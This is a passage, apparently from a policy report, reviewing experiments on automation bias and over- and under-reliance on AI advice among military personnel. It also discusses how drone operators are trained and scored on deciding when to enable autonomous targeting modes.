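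Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in Britain, France, Russia, Sweden, China, Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United States. The samples represented all adults except in China and Russia, where they covered only city dwellers. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether each of ten partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy.

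In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing. They also measured each participant's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. The table shows the estimated chance that participants changed their answer after AI advice.

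| Measure of AI background | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people with the least background in AI are somewhat averse to it, people with a little rely on it too much, and people with the most come closer to appropriate reliance. Their curve does not establish this, because it counts every change of answer, including changes that corrected a mistake, so a higher rate is not necessarily worse. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would give 2.5, so a typical participant had good reason to listen to an adviser with "extensive testing and training".

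Few participants were at the upper end of the knowledge scale, too, with only 25 answering both knowledge questions correctly. Another of Horowitz and Kahn's results is better evidence that knowledge helps. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of answer changes that corrected a mistake instead of creating one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased.

### Experiments with military personnel

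In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or under and had some university education. In the easier rounds, where a careful look at the picture was enough to find the answer, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Among trials with wrong advice, and after adjusting for differences such as practice scores, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2%.

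The cadets knew more about AI, but in that adjusted analysis, AI background did not predict who followed wrong advice. Their military training may have helped. Other possible explanations are how West Point selects cadets and the three years between the surveys, when AI tools became much more familiar.

Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that people were more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice. These figures probably overstate how often people rejected correct advice. According to the paper, the researchers selected trials in which the advice contradicted the participant's first answer, but the 516 cadet trials are close to the 524 expected from counting every easier round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9, because four of the nine experimental conditions used AI). If the researchers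 counted every such round, a cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, saw the algorithm agree and kept the answer would count as having rejected correct advice.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) reports two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of an AI targeting system. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were more willing to approve strikes based on information from human intelligence officers than from software, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. The team found no automation bias. Whether the preference for human sources was sound depends on which source was more reliable.

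*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, describes an Australian experiment that came closer to the decision to fire. Each of 81 trainee officers controlled a simulated remote gun while watching 12 clips in which a stranger approached friendly soldiers, with orders to shoot only after positively identifying hostile intent. Some clips carried correct AI-style labels, some wrong ones and some none. The labels made no statistically significant difference, though a sample of this size could have missed a modest effect.

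The trainees might have done better if they had used the correct labels. Judging from the published estimates for the sharper version of one set of scenes, they decided correctly about 93% of the time when the stranger held a rifle, but only about 29% of the time when the stranger held a camera. They often shot someone they should have spared, and correct labels did not measurably reduce these mistakes.

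In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments in which participants had to tell enemy fighters from civilians under uncertainty. Participants reversed their identifications when a robot adviser disagreed with them, even though it disagreed at random. Making the robot more humanlike increased trust only modestly.

The results may differ because people rely on advice when they cannot judge for themselves. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants who got every practice round wrong changed their answers after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those with perfect scores. Such reliance is risky for drone crews because fog, darkness and distance can weaken the operator's view and the software's recognition at the same time.

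People's written accounts of their own reliance may not match what they do, because they can be influenced without noticing it. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military ethical decisions, no participant with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, and one called it "useful for intel". Such comments are better evidence of participants' attitudes to the robot than of how much they relied on it.

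### How far these results apply to combat

Laboratory tasks may exaggerate automation bias if participants have no reason to care about the answer. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four. Several of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake. When specialists did tasks that matched their real work, the evidence was much weaker or absent.

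The experiments could also understate the bias. In the aircraft task, the advice was wrong about half the time, and participants saw only a few recommendations. An operator whose software has been right for months has had far longer to stop checking it. Kahn and colleagues also note that their design could not detect errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the system did not prompt them. A drone operator makes such an error by assuming a street is empty because the software has marked nobody in it.

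Nobody in these experiments was in danger, had a platoon calling for help or faced a commander demanding an answer. Such pressure could increase or reduce reliance on the software. Fear of killing civilians might make an operator more suspicious of it, while exhaustion might make the same operator accept whatever appears on the screen. The participants also judged one object or strike at a time and never had to decide whether to let a weapon choose its own targets over the next ten minutes, so the results are only indirect evidence about that decision.

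### Why people stop checking

Long runs of success reduce vigilance. Kahn and colleagues cite a research review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If one label in 200 is wrong and an operator checks 20 a day, ten days will pass between errors on average, and checking will come to feel pointless. Checking less may be reasonable while conditions stay the same, but it becomes dangerous if the operator keeps the habit after moving from dry fields to snow, where the old success rate no longer applies.

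Workload can produce the same behaviour in an operator who does not trust the system at all. Suppose each drone proposes a target every 40 seconds and a proper check takes 10 seconds. Four drones take up all the operator's time. With six, the operator can check at most two-thirds of the proposals and has to reject or approve the rest unseen. Warning this operator about automation bias would not give them more time. A commander would have to assign fewer drones or slow the rate of proposals.

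Software can also produce more targets than people are used to reviewing. Shereshevsky contrasts a human process that finds 100 targets in a year with an AI system that could generate 50 in a day. Shereshevsky warns that even if every target is lawful, forces may strike many that they would once have left alone. A crew can therefore be right to trust accurate software to identify each target and still give too little thought to whether the next strike is necessary.

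Time pressure probably increases reliance, but the aircraft experiment cannot isolate its effect because the harder rounds both gave participants less time and hid the aircraft better. In those rounds, participants changed their answers after AI advice more often, by about 3.5 percentage points.

Operators may also lose the skills they need to work without the system. A pilot who always uses terminal guidance gets little practice at flying the last few hundred metres, which makes manual flight a worse alternative. Their judgement can suffer too. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people who had classified images with help from a biased AI kept making its errors when they then worked without it. Their errors did not decline over the later trials, which suggests that they had learned a wrong rule rather than merely become distracted.

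Each crew member may believe that someone or something else has checked. For example, the pilot may assume that the software has identified the vehicle, while the commander assumes that the pilot has confirmed it. Two independent checks that each catch 90% of errors would together miss only 1%. If the commander just accepts the pilot's answer, the crew misses 10%, although its records show two approvals. Dobos and colleagues describe a related worry, "moral buffering", in which people defer to a machine partly to avoid feeling responsible for the result.

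Orders can also make people rely on a system more than its accuracy warrants. *Black Box Warfare*, as quoted by a reader on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), refers to reports that Israeli operators approved targets from the Lavender system in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think early accounts of approvals within seconds are probably incorrect, and attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the confidence levels commanders accepted. If a commander sets the standard too low, an operator who meets it is following policy, and retraining the operator will not fix the problem.

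### The cost of refusing a mode that works

Whether it is safer to decline an autonomous mode depends on what the crew does instead. CSIS estimates, based on interviews, that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. If the attempts are independent, four drones without it have a 48% chance of scoring at least one hit, while two drones with it have a 94% chance, using the middle of each range (15% and 75%). If the target is firing on friendly troops, an operator who insists on manual flight may leave them exposed for longer.

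In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on its own mistaken judgement instead. The Patriot crews of 2003 made the opposite mistake and trusted a system that was wrong. A general rule to trust the machine more, or to trust it less, would therefore have been wrong in one of these cases.

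Under-reliance is easier to overlook than over-reliance. A strike on the wrong vehicle leaves wreckage and usually leads to questions, but if an operator declines a sound attack, nobody may connect that decision with a later loss. Kahn and colleagues also cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action. A unit that reviews only bad strikes will therefore tend to teach its operators to refuse. It should also review refusals, asking whether the conditions matched the test record and whether waiting or another weapon would have been better.

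Refusing to enable the mode is still right when the system has no track record in the conditions or the crew cannot account for the people nearby. In those cases, the manual hit rate is irrelevant to whether the mode is safe. A good record with terminal guidance also does not justify using a search mode, because searching is a different task for the software.

### Whether explanations and displayed uncertainty help

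An explanation might identify the features that led the software to label a vehicle a tank, or the reports that led it to recommend a strike. The strongest military evidence for giving explanations comes from the Israeli experiments. Shereshevsky reports that more detailed information eliminated the gap between strikes recommended by software and by people, and *Black Box Warfare* reports in its abstract that explanations promoted more thoughtful evaluation. A 2023 monograph from the US National Intelligence University found that experienced professionals were more accurate when an AI gave more explainable recommendations, although people who considered themselves experts engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms.

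If explanations close a gap in approval by making people approve more strikes, they improve decisions only if the additional strikes are sound. An accurate explanation can also mislead. Software that mislabels an inflatable decoy as a tank might highlight its turret and tracks, which would make the wrong label more convincing. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that simplistic or hard-to-process explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that designs work best when they prompt people to check the output independently. A message such as "Last confirmed 12 minutes ago; area behind the house not visible" gives a crew something to check, while "Tank: turret detected" mostly repeats the label.

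Evidence about stating a system's reliability is also mixed. West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. Matched civilians changed theirs about as often under either description. The cadets' responsiveness is useful if the information about testing is true. In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was correct, so it gave the cadets unjustified confidence.

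The Australian trainees had been warned that the labels could be wrong, and Dobos and colleagues suggest that this may have led some to ignore all of them. A general warning does not help an operator decide which labels to doubt. A display that flags uncertain labels can help, but only to the extent that its uncertainty is well calibrated. Suppose 10 of 100 labels are wrong. If the display flags 20 labels, including 8 of the wrong ones, the operator can concentrate on those 20, and only 2 of the other 80 will be wrong. If the flags are unrelated to the errors, they will cover only 2 of the wrong labels on average, and checking them will be no better than checking 20 labels at random.

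Some designers want the system to adjust its own autonomy as confidence and trust change. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, simulated a human-AI team using such a system to plan a strike. In the simulation, trust collapsed under high uncertainty faster than the controls could reduce the AI's authority. The study had no human participants, and Maathuis and Cools chose the starting values themselves. One of their equations, as printed, makes trust fall as explanations improve. The simulation may help designers think about feedback, but it is not evidence that operators would rely on such a system appropriately.

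### Operators as animal handlers

Wood proposes that soldiers think of themselves as handlers of opaque AI systems, much as some soldiers handle combat dogs. A handler cannot see into a dog's mind but learns from long experience what the dog does well and when it is likely to misbehave. On this view, familiarity matters more than transparency. Handlers would join developers in training the system, try to trick or break it, accompany it on operations and help investigate its failures. They would also be responsible for deciding when to "take off the leash".

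Much of this is sensible. People who have seen software fail on shadows or unfamiliar ground can more easily recognise those conditions later. The comparison also helps operators remember that a well-trained system can still behave unexpectedly in a new place. It leaves a person responsible, although that person may still lack the time or information to prevent a mistake.

Familiarity is a less dependable guide to a drone's behaviour than to a dog's. If a system selects the wrong vehicle once in 100 attempts, an operator who watches 50 attempts has about a 60% chance of seeing no such error. They may feel they know the system well without having seen its most important failure. The drone may also destroy itself and the evidence, so the operator may never learn whether the selection was right. A software update can also change a drone's behaviour overnight, whereas a dog's habits change gradually.

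Wood acknowledges several differences between animals and AI weapons. A fault in networked software can spread to many weapons at once, and its causes are unlike fear or frenzy in an animal. Soldiers can also become too attached to machines that they need to be willing to lose. Wood cites an account of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. As a remedy, Wood proposes letting the handler get to know one AI program that can run on many replaceable drones.

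Webb and Hunt warn that someone who imagines a robot as a loyal friend, like a trained dog, will misunderstand a machine that runs through simple cycles of observing and acting. They also expect people to work with a growing variety of robots, often with little time to get to know any of them. An infantry unit that receives a new batch of drones before an attack could not build the relationship Wood describes.

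Wood offers no experiment comparing handlers with ordinary operators. A useful trial would give both groups the same system and hours of preparation, then compare how often each group enabled the system when it was about to fail and declined to enable it when it would have worked. Until someone runs one, crews can adopt the practical parts of Wood's proposal without relying on the intuition it is meant to develop. An operator who senses that something is wrong has good reason to stop and check, since a false alarm may cause only a delay. But feeling that everything is fine doesn't justify skipping a check, because an operator who has never seen the system fail will feel the same way just before it does.

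## How the judgement is taught and tested

In a simulator, operators can see a system fail before they rely on it in combat. The instructor can make the software miss a group of people or label an ambulance as an army truck, and nobody gets hurt if the trainee accepts the mistake. Whether this improves decisions about autonomous modes depends on what the trainees practise and how the instructor scores it.

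### Controls, limits and judgement

An operator has to know the controls and the system's limits, and be able to judge a situation. An operator who can lock onto a vehicle in two seconds may not know that nobody has tested the software in snow. Another may know the test record by heart and still enable the mode in untested conditions because a commander is demanding a strike.

| What the operator learns | Example | What teaches it | How to test it |
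|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | How to lock on, abort and check the active mode | Repetition on a simulator with the real controls | Time the steps and check that they are correct |
| Limits | The makers never measured this version below 80 metres | Test records, and practice in which the software fails | Ask whether the software has a record in a new set of conditions |
| Judgement | Whether to attack when a friendly platoon has not answered | Varied scenes with missing information, each followed by an explanation | Ask for a choice and a reason in unfamiliar scenes |

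Controls are the easiest of these to teach and score, because each step is either correct or not. A course can spend all its time on them and still produce operators who have never had to decide against using the mode.

### What existing courses contain

The US Army trains its new drone specialists for 15 weeks in Arizona, according to *The Army's new drone-first soldiers are already graduating from training school* (Nieberg, 2026). They learn to assemble, repair and fly many types of drone, by day and by night, against soldiers who play the enemy. More than 250 had graduated by late August 2026. Instructors adjust the material for every class and want graduates who can learn new equipment within hours. That may be enough time to learn a drone's controls, but it is too short to find out how its software performs in fog or snow.

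Shorter courses concentrate on flying and hitting targets. Soldiers on the three-week Unmanned Advanced Lethality Course first spend 20 to 25 hours in a simulator, which the U.S. Army treats as the threshold for proficiency. The course has raised its live engagements from five to 12 and added a final exercise, according to the U.S. Army's *Fort Rucker's Unmanned Advanced Lethality Course ramps up tactical drone training*. Task & Purpose reports that soldiers must positively identify a target, represented by a balloon, before a practice strike. Of the publicly described exercises in these courses, this comes closest to teaching judgement, but it doesn't test whether soldiers can recognise a surrender or an ambulance. A one-week basic course includes 22 hours of live flights, according to the U.S. Army's *Fort Benning prepares Soldiers to fly, fight with drones*.

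British soldiers need 30 simulator hours to enter a three-week attack-drone course run by a parachute battalion, and they log about 100 more during it, Forces News reports. At Lulworth, the army's drone centre, courses for pilots and commanders last from a week to a month and include lessons from Ukraine, according to Soldier's *Crash and burn*. A three-week course for a reconnaissance drone consists of ground school and two weeks of live flying (Halldale's *British Army Debuts New Drone Training Course*, 2026). The numbers are still small, with 282 personnel in centralised training and another 915 places planned (Halldale's *UK Army Reports 282 Personnel in Centralised sUAS Training*).

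New Zealand gives qualified operators three more weeks of training on FPV drones, during which they also build the drones and their fibre-optic controls (New Zealand Defence Force's *New Zealand Army advancing short-range drone capability with new course* (2026)). Australian soldiers train by hunting for targets in rough country with simulated explosives, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2026). Raheja's *One-Day Warriors*, an opinion article based partly on conversations with Ukrainian operators, puts FPV training in Ukraine at up to five weeks, or one to three months for full proficiency. Pilots practise for 20 to 200 hours.

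None of these public descriptions mentions a lesson on when to leave an autonomous mode off. This is only weak evidence that the courses omit it, because news articles rarely reproduce a syllabus and armies may keep such lessons secret. Some of the training drones may also have no autonomous mode. The US Army is creating the job of robotics technician, who will advise commanders on how best to deploy autonomous systems (Fletcher, 2026, *US Army creates robotics technician job to focus on drone warfare*). A technician at headquarters could help a commander plan, but the operator may be the only person who sees a van turn into the road.

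### The Gray Eagle gunnery device

The US Army's Gray Eagle is a large drone that carries Hellfire missiles. *Unmanned Aerial System Four-Dimensional Gunnery Training Device Development* (James, Gallogly and Miller, 2017) describes how its operators learned to fire them and a device the researchers built to improve the teaching. Operators trained for eight weeks on common subjects and another 25 on the Gray Eagle. The gunnery lessons the researchers observed took three days, split equally between a classroom and a simulator that reproduced the real control station.

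In the simulator, two-person crews followed checklists for pointing a laser at a target and launching a missile. James and colleagues write that the exercises focused mainly on "buttonology" and crew coordination. Each exercise began with the drone already at the correct height and position, so the crews never had to work out whether they could take the shot. Most soldiers finished simulator training after two exercises in each of the two seats.

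The new device, GUAVA, displays a block of terrain 20 kilometres square in three dimensions. An instructor can move the drone, the target and a pair of helicopters, ask the class whether the conditions for firing are right, and then play the scene through to a hit or a miss. By moving one object and replaying the scene, the instructor can teach students why a shot fails. One scenario is labelled "autonomous" only because the drone points its own laser at the target instead of relying on a helicopter, and people still choose the target.

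The device could also teach trainees something false. At true scale, the vehicles were too small to pick up with the stylus, so the developers enlarged them about a hundredfold. An enlarged tank could tower over a building that would have hidden a real one, so the device could show a hit when a real missile would have struck the building. Instructors had to hide targets behind hills instead. A simulator for autonomous modes would be more dangerous if its imitation software recognised vehicles in fog better than the real software does, because trainees would learn to trust the real software in the wrong conditions.

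James and colleagues evaluated GUAVA by having 17 instructors use it for 30 to 45 minutes and then fill out a questionnaire. Sixteen thought they were quite or extremely likely to find it useful in their job. Their comments produced 43 possible improvements, and the developers adopted 11. These answers are good evidence that instructors liked the device, but not that students learned more from it. The team announced a separate study of students in three classes. Even a good result would mainly concern the geometry of a shot, because the scenarios contain no civilians who might wander into the area.

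### The claim that one day is enough

Raheja argues that AI could cut a drone pilot's training to one day. Software would automate 80 to 90% of flight operations, and recruits would spend the morning in simulators and the afternoon supervising autonomous flights. Armies have reason to be interested in shorter training because small attack drones are reaching American squads faster than the army can train people to use them, according to Halldale's *US Army Drone Supply Outpaces Its Trained Operators* (2026).

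The claim is plausible for flying. Novices often miss in the last part of an attack, so a recruit who relies on terminal guidance may need far fewer hours of flying practice. However, Raheja reports no trial in which operators with one day of training flew missions. The 80 to 90% figure also covers only the flying, and a crew that hands over most of the flying still has to make nearly all the decisions about whether to attack.

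Automation can make those decisions harder to prepare for. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) describes Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that designers leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate, often without adequate support. For a drone crew, these tasks include comparing the day's conditions with those in the test record, estimating how many of the vehicles on a road are military, working out how far a friendly platoon could have driven, and identifying the last moment to abort.

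If a training day lasts eight hours, learning the controls takes two, and each practice scene takes 15 minutes including its explanation, the trainee can complete 24 scenes. Unless the instructor uses a simulator, all of them take place in one day's weather. A single day is also too short for the trainee to forget anything and find out what needs refreshing.

An operator trained in one day also cannot fly the attack by hand. This affects judgement, because if friendly troops are under fire and the only alternative to the mode is to do nothing, the operator has a strong reason to enable it despite any doubts. Raheja wants people to concentrate on judgement and strategy, but concedes that over-reliance on AI might erode skills. A one-day course would leave little time to build judgement or skills.

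### Letting trainees meet failures

The most relevant experiments on training come from a laboratory in Berlin that studies how people supervise machines. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) asked 24 engineering students to look after a simulated spacecraft's air supply, and excluded one who did not follow the instructions. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check the aid by looking up pressures, flows and tank levels themselves, but they also had two other tasks.

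All participants were warned that the aid might fail. During training, it never failed for one group. For the other group, it missed two of ten faults, and after each 20-minute unit the experimenter told participants how well they had detected faults. In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and missed the tenth. It later missed another and misdiagnosed the last one.

| Error in the test | Warned only | Warned, and met missed faults in training |
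|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18.2% |
| Overlooked the second | 22.2% | 18.2% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

Practice with missed faults made a large difference the first time the aid failed to raise an alarm when it should have. The groups were small, though: the percentages fit 8 of 10 people and 2 of 11, which are compatible with true rates of 44% to 97% and 2% to 52%. The benefit is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is uncertain.

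By the second missed fault, the group that had only been warned did almost as well as the other group. They seem to have learned from one real failure what they had not learned from the warning. In a drone unit, that first failure could be a strike on a bus, which is a good reason to have operators experience their first failure in a simulator.

Practice with missed faults did not protect participants from following the aid's wrong diagnosis. Of those who followed it, 80% had not checked everything they needed to. The other 20% had looked up all the information that proved the diagnosis wrong and followed it anyway. Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, in which participants practiced with wrong diagnoses instead of missed faults. Those participants checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not monitor the system more closely when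 the aid reported nothing.

Drone operators therefore need practice with each kind of failure. A trainee who has learned to search an unmarked street for people may still accept the label "tank" on a tractor. If the system's lock can jump to another vehicle, or the drone can miscalculate its own position, the exercises should include those failures too.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that simple practice cannot overcome complacency, in experts or in beginners. The Berlin results are compatible with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since nearly a fifth of participants still overlooked a fault the system had missed, even after training with failures. Simple practice with a system that works also differs from practice in which it fails, and might even make complacency worse. The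 review adds that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once, so an exercise in which the trainee only checks labels is too easy.

Failures can also make trainees too distrustful. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) found that failures affected users more strongly than good experience did. If the software fails in half of all training scenes, trainees may refuse to use it in conditions where it is right 95% of the time. Yet if it fails at a realistic rate of one in 100, a trainee will probably see no failures in 50 scenes. Instructors can include more failures than occur in reality, tell trainees so, and tie most of the failures to specific conditions. If the software works at noon but misses people at dusk, trainees can learn to doubt it at dusk rather than all the time. This approach is a reasonable inference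 from the experiments, but they did not test it.

### Feedback, variety, taking over and refreshers

Drone crews may never learn in combat whether they chose the right target, so immediate feedback from a simulator instructor, who does know, is especially valuable. However, the Berlin experiment cannot show how much feedback contributed, because the trained group both received feedback and experienced failures.

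Instructors should judge the decision by what the operator knew at the time, not by the outcome. In the earlier example of a friendly platoon that might have entered a wood, enabling the search mode carried a 20% risk of friendly fire, so an instructor who looked only at outcomes would praise a bad decision 80% of the time.

Varied scenes prevent trainees from memorising answers. The Gray Eagle crews trained with little variety because each exercise started from a position where they could fire. Instructors can vary the season, the traffic, the unit's orders and the video quality, and should sometimes change only one of these so that the trainee can see its effect. No experiment described here compared varied with repetitive scenes for drone operators, so the best mix is unknown.

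Operators also need to practise taking back control. Manzey and colleagues compared aids with different levels of automation and found that people had trouble returning to manual control after using the most automated one. In one drill, a trainee could fly with terminal guidance for 20 minutes, lose it without notice 600 metres from the target, and have to either fly on by hand or break off. In another, a bus could appear at different times before impact. If the attack can be aborted no later than six seconds before impact, a trainee has two seconds to stop it when the bus appears at eight seconds.

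Some of the necessary equipment already exists. In *Integration of First Person View drones in simulation* (2024), Hafeneder, an engineer at the French company Thales, proposes exercises with real drones in which the video gets noisier as the drone approaches a simulated jammer. The instructor can cancel the effect at any time for safety.

Hafeneder also explains why refreshers are difficult. A small drone's life cycle is like a smartphone's, and frequent software updates make it hard for a simulator to match the real system. The US Army dealt with this for its larger drones by reaccrediting their simulators after every software change (U.S. Army, *Army simulator provides readiness to drone flight crews*, 2017). That keeps the simulator up to date, but operators still have to unlearn the old version. If an update improves recognition at dusk but weakens it in smoke, a refresher should include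 dusk scenes in which the right answer has changed from "refuse" to "enable", and smoke scenes in which it has changed from "enable" to "refuse".

Another open question is how often operators need refreshers when nothing has changed. Bahner and colleagues trained participants on the aid and tested them in the same session, so their results do not show whether the benefit lasts a month.

### What carries over to combat

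Operators' skill with the controls probably transfers well when the simulator has the same controls as the real system. Their knowledge of the software's limits transfers only if the simulated software fails in the same situations as the real software, and the simulator's makers can check this against test results.

There is much less evidence for judgement. The Berlin participants were students who received €40 each, and their mistakes endangered nobody. They had to detect faults in a machine, while a drone operator also has to decide whether an attack is worth its risks. A useful study would train two groups of crews for the same number of hours, expose only one group to failures during training, and compare their decisions in a realistic field exercise several weeks later. Researchers could not safely repeat that comparison in combat, but a unit could record what its crews knew when they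 made each real decision and have someone outside the unit review a sample.

### A sample exercise

In this invented scene, an armoured carrier fired on friendly troops five minutes ago and then drove behind an empty barn. A minute later, a carrier of the same model came out and stopped in an open field. The troops expect more fire. The crew has a drone with terminal guidance that accepts no commands in the last 20 seconds of its approach. It also has a drone that a pilot steers through a fibre-optic cable all the way, but it would arrive four minutes later.

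The makers tested the guidance in daylight over fields like this one, with visibility of 3 kilometres or more. Visibility today is 5 kilometres. Only one friendly platoon in the region has carriers of this model. It reported a minute ago from a farm 6 kilometres away and agreed to stay there. The crew can see that the road 30 metres from the carrier is empty for 500 metres in each direction. Nobody lives nearby.

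The instructor runs the scene once as described and then changes one fact at a time.

| Change | Right choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | Enable | The carrier must be hostile, the conditions match the test record, and nobody can reach it before impact |
| Fog cuts visibility to 1 km | Do not enable; send the cable drone | Nobody has measured whether the guidance works in this fog |
| Haze cuts visibility to 3.5 km | Enable | The conditions are still within the tested range |
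| The platoon's last report is 25 minutes old, with no agreement to stay put | Do not enable; call the platoon | At 40 km/h it could have driven almost 17 km, so the carrier may be friendly |
| The report is equally old, but the platoon was 30 km away | Enable | The platoon could not have arrived yet |
| A van 250 m from the carrier is driving towards it at 50 km/h | Wait until it has passed, then check again | The van would be beside the carrier at about the time of impact, when nobody could abort |
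| The van has already passed and is 250 m beyond the carrier | Enable | It will be more than 500 m away at impact |

Each dangerous change to the scenario has a harmless counterpart, so a trainee cannot pass by refusing to enable the mode whenever fog, an old report or a van appears. The right alternative to autonomous targeting also depends on the change. A cable-guided drone helps in fog because its pilot can watch and turn away, but it does not help when a friendly platoon is missing, because a pilot who steers perfectly can still hit a friendly carrier.

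The trainee gets a minute to choose and give the reason in one sentence. The reason matters because a trainee can choose correctly by luck. Someone who refuses in the fog because "fog blocks the camera" will probably also refuse in the haze. The instructor explains the answer immediately, and mixes these scenes with others in different places so that the trainee doesn't learn to answer by recognising the barn.

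At least one scene should present a situation the checklist doesn't cover. Hollnagel and Dekker point out that departing from a procedure can be safer than following it in a situation its writers didn't foresee. For example, a scene could match the first version except that the carrier's crew climb out and wave a white cloth. The checks on visibility, the platoon and the road would all pass, but enabling the mode would still be wrong because the soldiers are surrendering.

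### How to score it

Instructors who use ordinary performance measures could penalise good judgement. Hafeneder proposes scoring reconnaissance pilots on how quickly they reach the target, how well they manage the battery, whether they stay hidden and how quickly they recover a lost satellite position. If an instructor scored attacks this way, a trainee who waited for the van would lose points for time and battery, while one who struck as it passed would score well.

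A single score for correct decisions is better but still leaves out too much. The table gives results for four invented trainees who each see 40 scenes in which they should enable the mode and 40 in which they should refuse.

| Trainee | Enabled wrongly | Refused wrongly | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always refuses | 0 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 50% |
| Always enables | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 50% |
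| Trainee A | 2 of 40 | 6 of 40 | 90% |
| Trainee B | 6 of 40 | 2 of 40 | 90% |

Total errors are not enough to compare trainees. Trainees A and B have the same total, but B enabled the mode three times as often when it was dangerous. Counting only wrong enabling would not be enough either, because a trainee who always refused would score best. A unit needs separate limits for wrong enabling and wrong refusal, with a stricter limit on wrong enabling if a mistaken strike is worse than a missed opportunity. The instructor should count running out of time as a refusal, since it has the same effect.

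A perfect result can also mean less than it seems. If a trainee makes no wrong decision to enable in *n* independent scenes that call for refusal, the highest true error rate *p* that fits the result at 95% confidence comes from

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Somebody with error rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of getting through all *n* scenes without a mistake. Setting that chance to 5% gives a *p* of about 10% for 30 scenes and about 1% for 300. Dividing three by the number of scenes gives roughly the same result. In the one-day course, 12 of the 24 scenes called for refusal, so a perfect score on those 12 could show only that the error rate on such scenes is probably below 22%.

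Scenes in which the trainee should enable the mode do not count towards *n*. An instructor who wants 300 scenes that call for refusal and an equal number that do not needs 600 scenes, which would take 50 hours at five minutes each. Few units will set aside that much time for every operator. They could combine the results of 20 operators who each face 15 refusal scenes, but that measures the group's average. An operator who wrongly enables the mode in 10% of refusal scenes has a 21% chance of getting through 15 of them without a mistake.

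The formula also assumes that the scenes are independent, but versions of the same scene are not. A trainee who never asks how old a position report is will make the same mistake in each version. Thirty versions of the field and the barn may therefore reveal little more than ten different scenes would. Operators may also make more mistakes when they are tired and frightened than they do in a classroom, so even 300 perfect decisions in training do not guarantee a 1% error rate in combat.

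### Is training an excuse for poor design?

An army that buys a confusing weapon may find it cheaper to retrain operators than to fix the weapon. After an accident, it can then blame the operator, who was certified to use it. Hollnagel and Dekker compare this use of training to Procrustes, the robber in Greek legend who stretched his guests or cut off their legs to fit his bed. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces automation bias to users, technical design and organisations, so training users addresses only part of the problem.

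The objection is right about many faults. If the display doesn't show how old a friendly position is, the makers should add the time to the display instead of teaching every operator to remember it. If an order to get ready can also make the weapon fire, as it did in the Patriot shootdown of an F/A-18, engineers should separate the two commands. *Only five months of flying experience could get you a spot* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports on a Pentagon search for pilots to test prototypes, under the motto "A drone that only performs well in an expert's hands isn't ready".

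But leaving training out can be just as dangerous. Hollnagel and Dekker describe how Boeing insisted that pilots of earlier 737s needed no training for the 737 MAX. The new aircraft had software that could push its nose down, and neither pilots nor airlines knew about it. Two of the aircraft crashed. Better design would have helped, and so would telling the pilots what the software did.

The sample exercise can help a unit decide which remedy it needs. If one operator in 20 overlooks the old position report, that person probably needs more practice. If nine do, the display is more likely to be at fault, and the unit should send the results to the manufacturer and keep the mode off in such situations until somebody fixes the display. Hawley's study of Patriot crews found both kinds of problem. Operators would still have to make some decisions even with an excellent display, because the software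 has no data showing that a silent platoon has moved or that the attack can wait until a family has left.

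## Who may authorise the mode and what training the rules require

An operator's authority to enable the mode in combat depends on decisions that officials and commanders make months or hours earlier. An operator who chooses correctly in every practice scene may still lack that authority.

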